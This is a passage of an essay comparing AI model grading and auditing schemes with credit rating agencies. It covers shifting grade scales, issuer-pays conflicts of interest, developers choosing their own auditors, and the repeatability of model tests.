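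An evaluator that recalculates quantile cut-offs for every edition changes its scale as Moody's did, but more often. Moody's moved its municipal ratings to an existing scale only once, and it could tell investors how the old letters matched the new ones. With recalculated quartiles, an A can match last year's AA in one edition and last year's BBB in the next, depending on which models joined the pool. Nobody has measured whether sales of AI models respond to such changes. The municipal case suggests they could, even if the evaluator publishes every number behind the letters.

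### Who pays for AI grades

Little in the public record suggests that developers pay for the main AI grades. Sima describes RiskRubric's core ratings as free to browse, with full test data to follow for enterprise users, and mentions no fee for developers. That would make it closer to a user-pays arrangement. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes RiskRubric, also sells training and certificate exams. The Indian evidence is a reason for the Alliance to disclose any such sales to companies whose models it grades, but it isn't evidence that those sales have affected a grade.

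Developers also seem to have limited control over what these schemes test. Song and colleagues chose CreditAudit's models, questions and templates themselves. RiskRubric invites readers to request models it hasn't covered, which could affect which models are included but not how they score. AI Energy Score's sample contract wording is the closest thing to a procurement rule, and it would give suppliers a financial interest in the score if buyers adopted it.

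AI auditing is moving towards the issuer-pays model faster than AI grading is. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Audits differ from letter grades, and companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts. But each developer will choose its auditor, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so a developer could pick an auditor before those standards are settled.

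Experience with credit ratings suggests some simple precautions. Developers could pay in full before an audit starts, so that the auditor keeps its fee even if the result is unwelcome, and could disclose every auditor they have approached. Auditors could disclose what else they sell to the same client. A regulator or industry body could go further and assign auditors to developers. None of these steps would help if the test is weak, because an independent auditor can pass a model on a weak test as easily as a compromised auditor can.

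### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between a bond and an AI model is that anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. A rating agency gets one outcome per borrower, often after years, and can't rerun the same year with a different economy. CreditAudit needed only 3,000 answers per model, so a sceptical buyer could rerun the test for one model, or use a hundred new templates instead of ten. Repeating the test works only if the developer keeps the tested version available. A company that offers its model only as an online service can change the model without renaming it.

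Evaluators can also publish raw scores, whereas borrowers often can't publish their accounts. In the mortgage crisis, investors had to rely on letter ratings partly because they couldn't analyse the mortgage pools themselves, but a buyer of an AI model can read ten scores in a minute. Publishing the questions is riskier, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Evaluators can keep some questions secret and still publish each model's result on every question, which is enough for others to recalculate the grades and their uncertainty.

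Because AI models are short-lived, a wrong grade does damage for months rather than the decades that a bond may last. But a rating agency's reputation depends on a long record, and AI evaluators may never build one if each model disappears before its failures can be counted. One witness told Levin's subcommittee that a banker had answered his questions with "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". Developers and evaluators could easily take the same attitude to a model that will soon be obsolete, unless evaluators keep publishing results for models after they are replaced.
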